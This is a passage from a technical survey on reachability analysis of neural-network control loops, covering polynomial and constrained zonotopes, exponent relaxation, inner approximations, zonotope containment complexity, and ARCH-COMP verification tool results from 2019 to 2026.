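This result calls for some caution, because the POLAR-Express paper later found that CORA's sets for a quadrotor benchmark did not contain some simulated runs. It is unclear whether the refined analysis has the same fault.

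### Bounds, plots and intersections

Even finding the range of a single coordinate is hard, because it means finding the extremes of a polynomial in many variables. Programs instead enclose the set in a zonotope, which ignores that terms share factors. The true range of α - α³ is ±0.385, but the enclosing zonotope gives ±2. Splitting α into a negative and a positive half and enclosing each separately narrows this to ±0.625. With 20 factors, splitting each once would produce 1,048,576 pieces.

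The program needs these ranges for every neuron, so a higher degree can make the analysis less precise if the looser bounds outweigh the better fit. Ladner and Althoff's refinement method avoids this by keeping the tightest bounds from all its earlier passes, including the first, which uses straight lines.

Checking whether the set overlaps an unsafe region, testing containment and plotting also rely on enclosing the set or splitting it. Enclosing it in a polytope can take time exponential in the square of the dimension. For plants that switch modes, the program can enclose the set in a zonotope before intersecting it with the switching surface, or use methods that avoid computing the intersection directly.

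### Exponent relaxation

Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications*, simplify the polynomial before enclosing it. Between -1 and 1, similar powers have similar values. For example, α⁴ and α² differ by at most 0.25. The program can therefore replace one power with the other, add the difference as an independent generator, and merge the two terms. Their example is the set

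(2, 2) + (1, 2)α₁α₂⁴ + (-1, 3)α₁α₂²

Relaxing the fourth power to a square gives

(2, 2) + (0, 5)α₁α₂² + (0.25, 0.5)β

The two terms nearly cancel in the first coordinate, and the new description preserves this cancellation. It gives the exact range for that coordinate, 1.75 to 2.25, while direct enclosure in a zonotope gives 0 to 4. The range for the second coordinate is slightly looser, -3.5 to 7.5 instead of -3 to 7.

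The published formula has a sign error for terms with only even exponents. It gives a range of 0 to 0.25 for α⁴ - α², which actually lies between -0.25 and 0. Shifting the centre in the opposite direction corrects this.

In a test on one handwritten digit, polynomial zonotopes without splitting took 0.16 seconds but could not prove that small changes to the image leave its classification unchanged. Splitting the output set gave a proof in 23.22 seconds, and exponent relaxation gave one in 0.27 seconds without splitting.

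In tests on random networks, relaxing the set before reducing it shrank the enclosing zonotope's area, measured in the two main directions, to between 19% and 85% on average of the area from direct reduction. For the largest ReLU network, which had ten outputs, the volume of the enclosing box fell to 0.04%, which corresponds to sides about 46% as long. Splitting was even more precise on that network, where the relaxed box had about 800 times the volume of the one from splitting, or sides almost twice as long. The tests cover only a single pass through a network, so they do not measure how relaxation errors accumulate in a control loop.

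### Constrained and matrix versions

Constrained polynomial zonotopes also require the factors to satisfy polynomial equations. For example, the equation α₁² + α₂² = 1 restricts (α₁, α₂) to a circle.

*Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained polynomial zonotopes for plants whose matrices are unknown. Measurements limit the possible matrices to a set, and the program multiplies this set by the set of states. Both sets have factors, so their product contains products of factors, which a constrained polynomial zonotope can store exactly but a constrained zonotope cannot. As new measurements arrive, the program intersects the old and new sets of matrices, which tightens the later reachable sets. The method also handles plants with polynomial equations.

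Here, "exact" describes each set operation. The result can still contain states that the true plant never reaches, because the set of possible matrices includes more than the true one. The description also grows quickly. If the matrix set and the initial state set each have ten generators, five steps without disturbances can produce 1,771,560 terms, or 33,032 after merging terms with the same exponents.

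Other recent work approximates the neurons differently, as Xie and Alanwar do with Chebyshev polynomials, or extends the sets to uncertain networks. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) study analog neural networks, which compute with electric currents. Small manufacturing differences make the weights vary from chip to chip. Two physical parameters cause most of this variation, so the method represents each weight as a cubic polynomial in them, plus a small error term. A matrix polynomial zonotope stores all the weights using shared factors, which preserves how they vary together.

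On three datasets, the analysis took 1 to 10 seconds per input, whereas circuit simulations took 14 minutes to 23 hours. The computed sets contained about 98% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs. They do not cover every chip, because the model limits each main parameter to three standard deviations from its normal value.

Wider limits also make the results harder to verify. For the breast cancer dataset, the network classifies 98% of test inputs correctly without variation. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues verified the correct answer for 96% of inputs with limits of one standard deviation, but for only 27% with limits of three. They tested only classifiers, without a control loop. Since a chip's deviations stay fixed after manufacturing, a loop analysis could represent them with the same factors at every control step, for as long as order reduction leaves those terms intact.

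## Measuring how much an over-approximation adds

Simplifying a set's description usually enlarges the set. The enlargement is hard to measure because programs over-approximate when they can't compute the exact reachable set. Researchers therefore measure conservatism on small problems whose exact reachable set is known, or they use a substitute for the exact set.

### Measures that can disagree

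Even when the exact set is known, the choice of measure matters. Suppose the exact set is a diamond with corners 1 unit from the origin along each axis. One program encloses it in a square box, and another encloses it in a diamond stretched to 1.5 units along the first axis.

| Measure | Box | Stretched diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Area ratio | 2 | 1.5 |
| Box widths (exact set: 2 by 2) | 2 by 2 | 3 by 2 |
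| Hausdorff distance | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Gap along the first axis | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gap along the diagonal | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Only the box proves the step safe if the unsafe region is x₁ ≥ 1.2, and only the stretched diamond does if the region is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.6.

Volume takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. A zonotope's volume is 2ⁿ times the sum of |det| over every choice of n generators. At order 10, the sum has about 50 million determinants in six dimensions and 10¹⁶ in twelve. Volume ratios also depend heavily on the dimension. A set that is 10% too wide in every direction has 1.21 times the correct area in the plane and 3.1 times the correct volume in twelve dimensions. Raghuraman and Koeln correct for this by taking the n-th root of the ratio. An error that adds little volume can still matter, because a long, thin spike may reach the unsafe region.

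The widths of a zonotope's enclosing box are easy to compute, but they don't reflect the error from replacing generators with an axis-aligned box until a later step rotates the set.

The Hausdorff distance detects an error in any direction. For two convex sets, one inside the other, the largest distance occurs at a corner of the outer set, so an exact calculation may have to check every corner. The distance also depends on the units. If a state combines a position and an angle, switching from metres to centimetres makes the position count 100 times as much.

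A cheaper option is to compare how far the two sets extend in a few chosen directions. In a direction d of length 1, a zonotope extends to

d·c + |d·g₁| + … + |d·gₚ|

For convex sets, the largest gap over all directions equals the Hausdorff distance, so measuring the gap in only some directions can underestimate that distance but never overestimate it. Wetzlinger and colleagues note that how informative this method is can depend strongly on the directions chosen. For a single safety question, the natural choice is the directions perpendicular to the faces of the unsafe region.

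### Simulated runs as a substitute

When the exact reachable set is unknown, researchers often compare the over-approximation with simulated runs. Apart from numerical error, every simulated state is reachable, but the runs rarely come close to the extremes. They therefore underestimate the reachable set and make the excess look larger than it is.

The effect can be large when many disturbances act independently. Suppose a state is the sum of twelve disturbances, each between -1 and 1. It can reach 12, but the largest value in a thousand random runs is typically a little over 6. Compared with those runs, even the exact range would look almost twice as wide as it should be.

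This hardly matters for Fingerhut and colleagues' eight-layer networks, where the zonotopes became more than a million times larger than the sampled sets. It matters more for moderate factors, such as the eightfold width that Xie and Alanwar estimated from random runs in their Chebyshev experiment.

### Bounds from the inside

An inner approximation gives a guaranteed bound on the error of an over-approximation without requiring the exact reachable set. Suppose the inner approximation I lies inside the reachable set R, which lies inside the over-approximation O, and the Hausdorff distance between I and O is d. Every point of O is then within d of a point in I, which also belongs to R, so O exceeds R by at most d. Every point of R is in O and so is also within d of I, which means d bounds the error of I too.

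For example, suppose the loop x′ = x - 0.5 tanh(x) starts between -1 and 1. The slope of the right-hand side lies between 0.5 and 0.79 on this range, and the centre, x = 0, maps to 0. By the mean-value theorem, x = 1 therefore maps to a value between 0.5 and 0.79, and x = -1 to a value between -0.79 and -0.5. The function is continuous, so it also takes every value between -0.5 and 0.5. This gives an inner approximation of [-0.5, 0.5] and an outer one of [-0.79, 0.79], so neither can be wrong by more than 0.29 at either end. The exact range is [-0.62, 0.62], so the inner approximation is off by 0.12 at each end and the outer one by 0.17.

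The inner range is 63% as wide as the outer one. Halving the initial set raises the ratio to 82%, because the slope varies less over a smaller set. But a stronger controller can make the method fail. For x′ = x - 1.5 tanh(x), the slope changes sign, so its smallest magnitude is zero and the inner range shrinks to a single point, even though the exact range is [-0.21, 0.21].

### RINO

Goubault and Putot, in *RINO* (2022), apply this idea to neural loops with sigmoid or tanh controllers. The function is now the loop's whole solution, from the initial state to the state at a given time. The program encloses this solution and its slopes with zonotopes, using Taylor expansions in time for the plant. If input i extends rᵢ on either side of its centre, the range of a state variable extends from its central value by at least

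r₁ · min|slope₁| + … + rₙ · min|slopeₙ|

and by at most the same sum with the largest slopes. The program also has to enclose the central value. This uncertainty widens the outer range and narrows the inner one, which can end up empty.

Goubault and Putot tested RINO on seven of the ten benchmarks from the Verisig 2.0 paper, some with two controllers and one in two versions. The table shows some of the ranges at the final time. TORA is the cart with a rotating weight, and B1, B3 and B4 are small nonlinear systems.

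| Loop and controller | Variable | Outer width | Inner width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, tanh | Position of the controlled car | 1.14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| TORA, tanh | x₂ | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.70 |
| B4, tanh | x₂ | 0.012 | 0.0068 | 0.58 |
| Mountain car in discrete time, sigmoid | Position | 0.188 | 0.095 | 0.51 |
| B3, tanh | x₁ | 0.027 | 0.0085 | 0.31 |
| B1, sigmoid | x₁ | 0.052 | 0.013 | 0.25 |

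Cruise control also has three variables with a ratio of 1, but they describe the lead car, which the network does not control. Excluding these, RINO found a nonempty inner range for only 12 of 37 state variables.

A ratio of 0.25 guarantees only that the outer range is at most four times as wide as the true one. For B1, simulated runs came very close to the outer bounds, so the outer range was much tighter than this guarantee, and most of the gap between the inner and outer ranges came from the inner one. Simulations can therefore show that the guarantee from an inner approximation is pessimistic.

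Inner ranges can also prove a violation. Goubault and Putot considered the requirement that x₁ in B1 never exceed 1. The outer range could only indicate a possible violation, but the inner range contained values above 1, which proved that the loop violates the requirement.

When a requirement involves several variables, a separate inner range for each variable is not enough. For example, if x₁ always equals x₂, both may range from -1 to 1, but the loop never reaches (1, -1). RINO computes joint inner sets as skewed boxes, which can be empty even when the separate ranges are not. This happened in B1, where the reachable states soon lie almost on a curve.

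Comparing two over-approximations is less informative. On B2, Verisig 2.0's range was 2.6 times as wide as RINO's in one variable and 0.6 times as wide in the other. RINO found no inner range there, so the comparison does not show how much wider either tool's range was than the exact range. RINO was 39 to 501 times faster than Verisig 2.0 on the benchmarks used to compare them.

### Linear systems with a chosen error

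For linear plants without a network, a program can compute a set to within an error that the user chooses in advance. The method of Wetzlinger and colleagues bounds the Hausdorff distance from the exact set by adding up separate errors:

- Between two time points, the program encloses curved paths using straight lines and a correction. This error affects only the current time interval and shrinks at least in proportion to the time step.
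- The effect of uncertain inputs adds an error at every step. Each contribution shrinks with the square of the time step, so the total still shrinks when shorter steps make the contributions more numerous.
- Order reduction also adds an error at every step. The program bounds it by the distance from the centre to a corner of the box that replaces the surplus generators.

The bound for order reduction can be loose because it is computed as if the replaced generators had contributed nothing to the original set. In the earlier six-generator example, Girard's method replaced four generators with a box whose half-widths are both 0.9. The bound is √(0.9² + 0.9²) = 1.27, but the actual Hausdorff distance is 0.57.

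The program divides the permitted error among these sources. It halves the time step until the first two errors fit within their shares, then raises the zonotope order until the reduction error does too. This always succeeds because smaller time steps shrink the first two errors as far as necessary, and the program can eliminate the reduction error by skipping reduction.

Once the error is known to be at most ε, the program can compute an inner approximation by shrinking the outer set by ε on all sides, which keeps only the points whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely in the outer set. To make this practical in n dimensions, the program replaces the ball with a larger polytope that has only 2n corners, and the result is a constrained zonotope. The replacement makes the approximation less precise, so the program must first divide the permitted error by √n, which is about 3.5 in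 twelve dimensions.

Verification then works as follows:

1. Estimate a suitable error from simulations.
2. Compute the outer and inner sets.
3. If the outer set satisfies the specification, report that the system is safe.
4. If the inner set violates it, report that the system is unsafe.
5. Otherwise, reduce the permitted error to between 10% and 90% of its previous value and repeat.

On ten benchmark instances with 48 to 1,000 state variables, the program verified all eight safe ones and falsified both unsafe ones. It needed one to four rounds and between 1.7 and 191 seconds. On a small electrical circuit, reducing the error from 0.04 to 0.01 only about doubled the time, from 0.26 to 0.55 seconds.

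If the reachable set is flat, for example because some variable has no uncertainty, shrinking it leaves nothing, so the method cannot falsify the system. The loop would also never end if the reachable set only just touched the unsafe region, since the outer set would always overlap the region and the inner set never would.

### Obstacles in neural loops

Several parts of this method depend on superposition, which keeps an error at one step from feeding into the next. In a neural loop, the error does feed in. If one step of the loop stretches distances by at most a factor L, and enclosing that step adds an error of δ, the total error follows

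e(k+1) ≤ L · e(k) + δ

With L = 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10δ. With L = 1.2, the bound reaches about 45,000δ after 50 steps. The added error δ also grows as the sets grow.

A shorter time step does not remove the network's error either, because the controller acts only once per control step. It can also make the result worse. When Goubault and Putot reduced the time step on B1 from 0.05 to 0.01, the outer range of x₁ with the sigmoid controller became 1.8 times as wide and the inner range disappeared. They explain that smaller steps improve the Taylor expansion but require the program to enclose sets more often. To make the network's error arbitrarily small, a program would have to split the sets or approximate the neurons better, and either can greatly increase the computation.

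Shrinking the outer set is also valid only if the reachable set is convex. In the opening section's one-neuron example, the reachable set has a dent, and the Hausdorff distance between it and its convex hull is 0.414. Shrinking the hull by that amount leaves a set that contains (0, 1.03), but the loop reaches no state with x₁ = 0 and x₂ above 1. Using the shrunken set as an inner approximation could therefore "prove" a violation that never happens.

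RINO avoids the convexity problem because it derives its inner ranges from slopes. But the user sets the time step, and the program does not keep refining its sets to reach a chosen error. The method is also less suited to ReLU controllers. The slope of an unstable ReLU can be 0 or 1, so the smallest slope of the whole loop is often zero.

### Testing whether one zonotope contains another

Measuring an error often involves testing whether one set contains another. A program can bound the Hausdorff distance by finding how far the inner set must expand to contain the outer one. Containment can also prove safety for all future time, because if the next reachable set lies inside the current one, the loop can never leave the current set.

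A linear program can easily test whether a zonotope contains a given point. It finds factors that produce the point and makes the largest magnitude among them as small as possible. The point is in the zonotope if that magnitude is at most 1. Kulmburg and Althoff prove in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* that testing whether a zonotope contains another zonotope is much harder. A single point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer one is enough to show that containment fails, but no algorithm can always decide the question in polynomial time unless P = NP, even if the inner zonotope is a box.

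The problem is solvable in polynomial time if the dimension is fixed, because a zonotope with m generators in n dimensions has at most 2·C(m, n-1) faces of the highest dimension. But at order 10, this limit is 11 million in six dimensions and about 2 × 10¹⁵ in twelve.

The same problem arises in network verification. A network with one hidden layer and no biases computes a sum of terms ReLU(aᵢ·x) minus a sum of terms ReLU(bⱼ·x). The first sum measures how far a zonotope built from the vectors aᵢ extends in the direction x, and the second does the same for the vectors bⱼ. The network's output is therefore positive for some x exactly when the second zonotope does not contain the first.

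*Open Problem* (2025) raised the question of whether the dimension could affect only a constant factor in the running time, rather than the exponent. In 2026 Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network has a positive output is W[1]-hard in the input dimension. Under a standard assumption, this rules out an algorithm whose exponent doesn't depend on the dimension.

### A linear program that is usually enough

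Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, give a fast test that can confirm containment but not disprove it. A zonotope with centre c₁ and generators G₁ lies inside one with centre c₂ and generators G₂ if there are a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

G₁ = G₂Γ

c₂ - c₁ = G₂β

and the absolute values in each row of Γ, plus the matching entry of β, add up to at most 1. The test writes each inner generator as a combination of outer ones, without using any outer generator more than once in total.

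In the example at the start of this section, the diamond has generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, -0.5), and the box has generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every entry of Γ is 0.5 or -0.5, so the absolute values in each row add up to 1 and the test succeeds. The test is exact when the outer generators are linearly independent, as they are here.

Even without this condition, the test seems to miss few containments. In Kulmburg and Althoff's timing tests on random zonotopes, the linear program gave the right answer for every pair. They call the test necessary but not sufficient for containment, but Sadraddini and Tedrake's theorem proves the reverse. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) later proved a result about the test's precision that helps explain its reliability.

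Kulmburg and Althoff also tested a search for a point of the smaller zonotope that lies outside the larger one. The search was faster than the linear program when containment failed but slower when it held, so they recommend running both in parallel. For zonotopes with twice as many generators as dimensions, their exact method based on faces would have needed about 800 gigabytes of memory beyond ten dimensions. Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, in *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, add random tests that confirm containment only with some probability, which is not enough for a safety proof.

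The linear program can also help with order reduction. The user fixes the directions of the new generators, and the program finds the shortest lengths for which the test confirms that the new zonotope contains the old one. The test has one unknown for each pair of an old and a new generator. Reducing the 1,306 generators of the earlier six-variable loop to 60 would therefore involve about 78,000 unknowns and take far more computation than Girard's method.

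### Reductions that shrink the set

The description of an inner approximation can also become too long, and a program must then replace the set with a smaller one instead of a larger one. Raghuraman and Koeln's method keeps the longest generators and adds each of the others to the kept generator with which it has the largest dot product, reversing its sign if necessary. The two generators then share a factor, so the new set contains only points from the old one.

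For the six-generator zonotope from the section on early reductions, this gives (2.2, 1.1), (0.9, 2.2), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, -0.3). The area falls 6%, from 28.28 to 26.68, whereas Girard's method raised it to 36.84 with the same number of generators. In Raghuraman and Koeln's tests on 100 random zonotopes in the plane, reducing five generators to three gave an average volume ratio of 0.84 after taking the square root, which corresponds to losing roughly 30% of the area.

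Constrained zonotopes need more work, because removing an equation can enlarge the set. Raghuraman and Koeln first remove a generator and an equation, then shrink the remaining generators until the linear program confirms that the new set lies inside the old one. In one two-dimensional example, the reduced set had a volume ratio of 0.86. An ordinary zonotope inside the same set reached 0.83 and a box 0.46, again after taking the square root.

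These reductions keep an inner approximation valid, but in a neural loop the program also has to pass the set through the controller. An enclosure of the network adds outputs that the controller never produces, so the result may contain unreachable states even if every state in the original set was reachable.

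## How verification tools set the trade-off, 2019 to 2026

Because the exact reachable set of a neural loop is usually unknown, developers rarely know how much excess a setting adds. They adjust a tool until its sets are tight enough to prove the requirement, then try to make it faster. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, documents many of these choices. Its category for neural control loops began in 2019.

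Each benchmark consists of a plant, a trained controller, an initial set and a requirement over a fixed period. A tool has to prove that the loop meets the requirement or find a violation. The organisers publish each tool's verdicts and running times, usually with plots of the computed sets, but do not rank the tools.

### From three tools to four

*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes the first competition, which had three tools and five benchmarks. NNV used star sets for the network and CORA for the plant. Sherlock replaced the network with a polynomial, Verisig turned it into differential equations, and both then used the Taylor models of Flow\*. Sherlock produced results for four of the benchmarks, and NNV and Verisig for two each.

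The slowest part of the computation already varied between benchmarks. Sherlock took 19 seconds on TORA, the cart with a rotating weight, and spent 88% of that time on the network. It took 329 seconds on a unicycle model of a car and spent 97% of that time on the plant.

Sasaki and colleagues published the latest results in July 2026, for 12 benchmarks with 23 instances. Four tools took part:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes and settled 21 instances, one of them only for a smaller initial set.
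- CROWN-Reach inserts linear bounds on the network into Taylor models of the plant. It settled 21 of the 22 instances for which it has results.
- JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and settled 15 of 17.
- immrax uses intervals, or polytopes stored as inequalities, and has results for six instances.

None of the four tools enumerates exact pieces or uses hybrid zonotopes. Their absence is weak evidence against those methods, because a method appears in the competition only if its developers enter a tool. NNV, for example, took part until 2025.

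### The settings

The tools have different settings, but most of them trade precision against computation. For example, the Taylor degree in space limits the powers of the starting state in a polynomial, and the degree in time limits the powers of the time since the step began.

| Setting | Change for more precision | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope order | Raise | More generators to send through every layer |
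| Taylor degree in space | Raise | Many more terms when there are many state variables |
| Taylor degree in time | Raise | More work in each time step |
| Error tolerance | Lower | Shorter time steps |
| Cutoff | Lower | More small terms to store |
| Time step | Shorten, up to a point | More steps, and more chances for wrapping |
| Number of initial subsets | Raise | One full analysis per subset |

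The best settings differ greatly between problems. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) lists those used for POLAR, a Taylor model tool that took part that year.

| Benchmark and controller | Time step (seconds) | Taylor degree | Bernstein degree | Cutoff | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, ReLU | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 |
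| Attitude control, sigmoid | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 10.5 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.39 |
| TORA, ReLU | 0.025 | 7 | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 502 |
| Quadrotor, sigmoid | 0.005 | 4 | 4 | 10⁻⁶ | 647 |

The two TORA rows have the same plant but different controllers, initial sets and requirements. For the ReLU controller, POLAR needed degree 7, which allows up to 330 terms per state variable, compared with 70 at degree 4. It also needed time steps a quarter as long and an initial set split into 36 subsets. On the quadrotor, POLAR took 1,000 time steps to cover 50 control steps.

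JuliaReach uses much simpler polynomials. In 2026, it used degree 1 in space in every case where Sasaki and colleagues state its settings, so its polynomials for the plant describe zonotopes. With twelve state variables, each polynomial then has at most 13 terms, compared with 1,820 at degree 4. A higher degree might not help much, because JuliaReach converts its Taylor models to zonotopes at every control step and loses the curvature.

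### The same problem over several years

CORA's times for the quadrotor and JuliaReach's times for TORA with the ReLU controller show how much settings and software can affect running time. The tools ran on their developers' own computers in 2022 and on a shared server from 2023.

| Year | CORA, quadrotor (seconds) | JuliaReach, TORA with ReLU (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,942 | About 2,040 |
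| 2023 | 358 | About 1,500 |
| 2024 | 215 | 184 |
| 2025 | 30 | 232 |
| 2026 | 33 | 66 |

JuliaReach divided the initial set into 240 boxes every year. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) lists its 2023 settings as degree 3 in space, degree 8 in time and a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists its 2024 settings as degree 1 in space, degree 3 in time and a tolerance of 0.03. With the coarser settings, JuliaReach proved the same requirement eight times faster. Much of the earlier precision was therefore unnecessary for this requirement, though software changes may account for some of the speed-up.

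The drop from 232 to 66 seconds came after JuliaReach's developers restructured its Taylor model libraries. Sasaki and colleagues explain that updates to the Julia compiler had made the old code much slower, so part of this gain only recovered lost speed. The settings and the number of boxes did not change.

But some precision is essential. In 2023, CORA still needed curved approximations for some of the quadrotor controller's neurons. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) note in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark, which may explain most of the drop from 215 to 30 seconds. The developers did the same in 2026.

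### Few precise runs or many cheap ones

If a tool's reachable sets are too loose when it starts from the whole initial set, it can divide the initial set and analyse each part separately. Smaller initial sets usually give tighter enclosures, and if every part meets the requirement, so does the whole. The table compares the results of this approach in 2026, with the number of subsets in brackets where Sasaki and colleagues give one.

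| Benchmark | Uncertain initial variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 9 s | 3 s (12) | 66 s (240) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Unknown | 67 s (225) | 825 s (72) |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 2 | 412 s (recursive splitting) | 135 s (640) | Not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 2 | 2.3 s | 22 s (25) | 7.6 s |
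| Quadrotor | 6 | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024) | Unknown |

On TORA, JuliaReach took about 0.27 seconds per box, much less than CORA took for its single run, but it needed so many boxes that its total time was seven times CORA's. CROWN-Reach needed only 12 subsets and was the fastest on TORA, but on the quadrotor it took over 100 times as long as CORA.

Dividing a set into s parts along each of d directions gives s^d subsets. Halving every width takes 16 subsets for four uncertain variables, 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve. A tool can therefore keep each set's description short and still do exponential work. The exponent depends on the number of uncertain variables, whereas in the worst case for exact splitting it depends on the number of neurons and control steps.

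The quadrotor benchmark allows each of six variables to start anywhere between -0.4 and 0.4, but JuliaReach proved the requirement only when they start between -0.004 and 0.004. Covering the full initial set with boxes of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes. At about 10 seconds per box, analysing them one after another would take some 300,000 years. This is only a rough guide, because larger boxes might work in parts of the initial set.

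A higher Taylor degree can reduce the number of subsets. For a smooth function, the remainder of a degree-k polynomial shrinks roughly with the (k+1)-th power of the set's width. Making the remainder 100 times smaller therefore requires dividing each width by 10 at degree 1, but only by about 3.2 at degree 3. With six uncertain variables, and 3.2 rounded up to 4 parts per variable, degree 1 needs a million subsets and degree 3 needs 4,096. This calculation does not apply at a ReLU's kink, where the function is not smooth and a higher degree helps much less.

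A tool can split some directions more finely than others. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's three position variables into eight parts each and one velocity into two, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 subsets. Eight parts in all six directions would have given 262,144. A tool can also analyse the subsets in parallel, because they are independent.

Splitting can also fail to end. In 2019 NNV had no result for a benchmark with three state variables because CORA, which it used for the plant, kept dividing the sets to make them more precise until it ran out of memory. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe this as a seemingly infinite recursion.

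The number of subsets also depends on how well the tool suits the controller. In 2024, NNV verified TORA's ReLU controller in 20 seconds, but needed 768 subsets and 282 seconds for the controller with ReLU neurons and a tanh output layer, and 384 subsets and 411 seconds for the sigmoid controller. JuliaReach verified both of these in under two seconds without splitting, but needed 240 boxes for the ReLU controller. On a pendulum with only two state variables, NNV needed 1,400 subsets and 471 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 12 boxes and 14 seconds.

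Training can make a larger difference than the choice of tool. The two navigation controllers in the table have the same architecture and task, but the standard one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one.

### What the running times leave out

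In 2026, unlike in earlier comparisons, all four tools ran on the same server. But CORA runs in MATLAB and JuliaReach in Julia, which differ in speed. CROWN-Reach can use graphics processors to compute its bounds on the network, but the server's published specification lists none. The ratio of two tools' running times therefore reflects the whole software packages, not just how they describe sets.

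The times also leave out the work of finding good settings. Developers know the benchmarks in advance, and the 12 used in 2026 were the same as in 2025. CORA's 33 seconds on the quadrotor covers one run with tuned settings, and a new user with a new loop might need many runs to find good settings.

immrax analyses a different loop. It assumes that the controller reacts continuously, while in the benchmarks the control input stays constant between readings. This can change the correct answer. On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation in its version of the loop, while the other three tools proved that the original version meets the requirement. On attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues' table lists immrax's result as a violation, but their text describes it as a proof. immrax's 0.12 seconds on cruise control, compared with CORA's 3.2, is therefore not a fair measure of its speed on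 the original problem.

The results also do not measure how conservative the computed sets are. A proof shows only that the sets were tight enough for one requirement. Two tools can both verify a benchmark even if one computes much larger sets than the other. With a slightly stricter requirement, one tool might succeed and the other fail.

Comparing running times also makes sense only if each tool's sets contain the reachable set. Sasaki and colleagues report no sets that fail this condition, but they do not discuss the invalid quadrotor sets that Wang and colleagues found with CORA.

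### Docking and the cart-pole

No tool proved the requirement for the full initial set on two of the 2026 benchmarks, spacecraft docking and CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Network size does not explain these failures, because no controller in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers.

In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. The organisers attribute the benchmark's difficulty to this requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition, and describe the plant and controller as fairly simple. The size of the reachable sets also matters, because CORA's set grows so quickly that almost any requirement would be hard to verify.

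The requirement also leaves little room for error. At the closest starting point, 99 metres from the target, the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second and the spacecraft can start at up to 0.396 metres per second, less than 2% below the limit. An enclosure that overestimates that speed by 0.01 metres per second cannot prove safety. JuliaReach did verify the benchmark when each velocity component started within half its allowed range, which lowers the fastest start to 0.198 metres per second.

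Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes might solve the docking problem, because only four variables are uncertain. In 2022 POLAR analysed four small boxes at corners of the set and found no violation. Each took about 57 seconds. Covering the whole set would take 15,876 boxes of that size, or about ten and a half days of computation if the analysis succeeded on every box.

For CartPole, the organisers suspect the high frequency of the control steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 control steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. An excess of 1% per step would compound to a factor of 1.64 over 50 steps and 145 over 500. This explanation is plausible, but the competition does not test it by changing only the control step. The target is also narrow. From 8 seconds onwards, the cart's position must stay within 0.001 of the centre, although it can start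 up to 0.1 away.

CORA verified CartPole only after its developers cut the initial range of every variable to 40% of its original width. The smaller set has 2.6% of the original volume, and the analysis took 227 seconds. Covering the full set would take 81 boxes of that size, three along each of the four dimensions, and about five hours of computation if each took as long. But the outer boxes may be harder to verify than the central one, and Sasaki and colleagues do not report trying this.

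One statistical tool, GoTube, did confirm the requirement for the full CartPole set, taking 40 seconds in 2024. It samples the loop's behaviour and does not carry an enclosure from step to step, so its errors do not accumulate in the same way. But its results in that competition have a confidence level of only 90%, so they are not proofs.

### Choosing settings automatically

If the software is correct, a bad choice of settings wastes time but cannot make an unsafe loop look safe. Every setting gives a valid over-approximation, so a program can try any number of settings and use the first one that gives a proof. With a statistical tool, by contrast, repeating a test until it succeeds weakens the guarantee.

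Failed attempts need not add much time if the program starts with fast settings. If each attempt takes four times as long as the one before, the failed attempts together take less than a third as long as the successful one. The difficulty is deciding which setting to change, because raising the wrong one adds computing time without tightening the sets.

More effort can even make the sets larger. Suppose each time step of length h adds an error of h² from the Taylor expansion and a fixed error of 0.0001 from enclosing the result. Over one unit of time there are 1/h steps, so the total error, ignoring any growth between steps, is

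h + 0.0001/h

A step of 0.01 gives the smallest total, 0.02. Steps of 0.1 and 0.001 both give 0.101, about five times as much. The best step depends on the other settings. If a higher zonotope order cuts the fixed error to 0.000001, the best step becomes 0.001 and the total falls to 0.002.

*Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) presents a method that sets the time step, the zonotope order and the degree of the plant's Taylor expansion while it computes the reachable set, so the user does not have to choose them. Earlier tools such as Flow\* adapted the degree or the step size, but only within limits set by the user.

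The 2021 method is for nonlinear plants without neural controllers. For a neural loop, the program must also set how closely to approximate each neuron and when to split the initial set. A shorter time step does not reduce the network's error, so an automatic method must determine whether the plant or the network causes most of the excess before it adjusts any settings.

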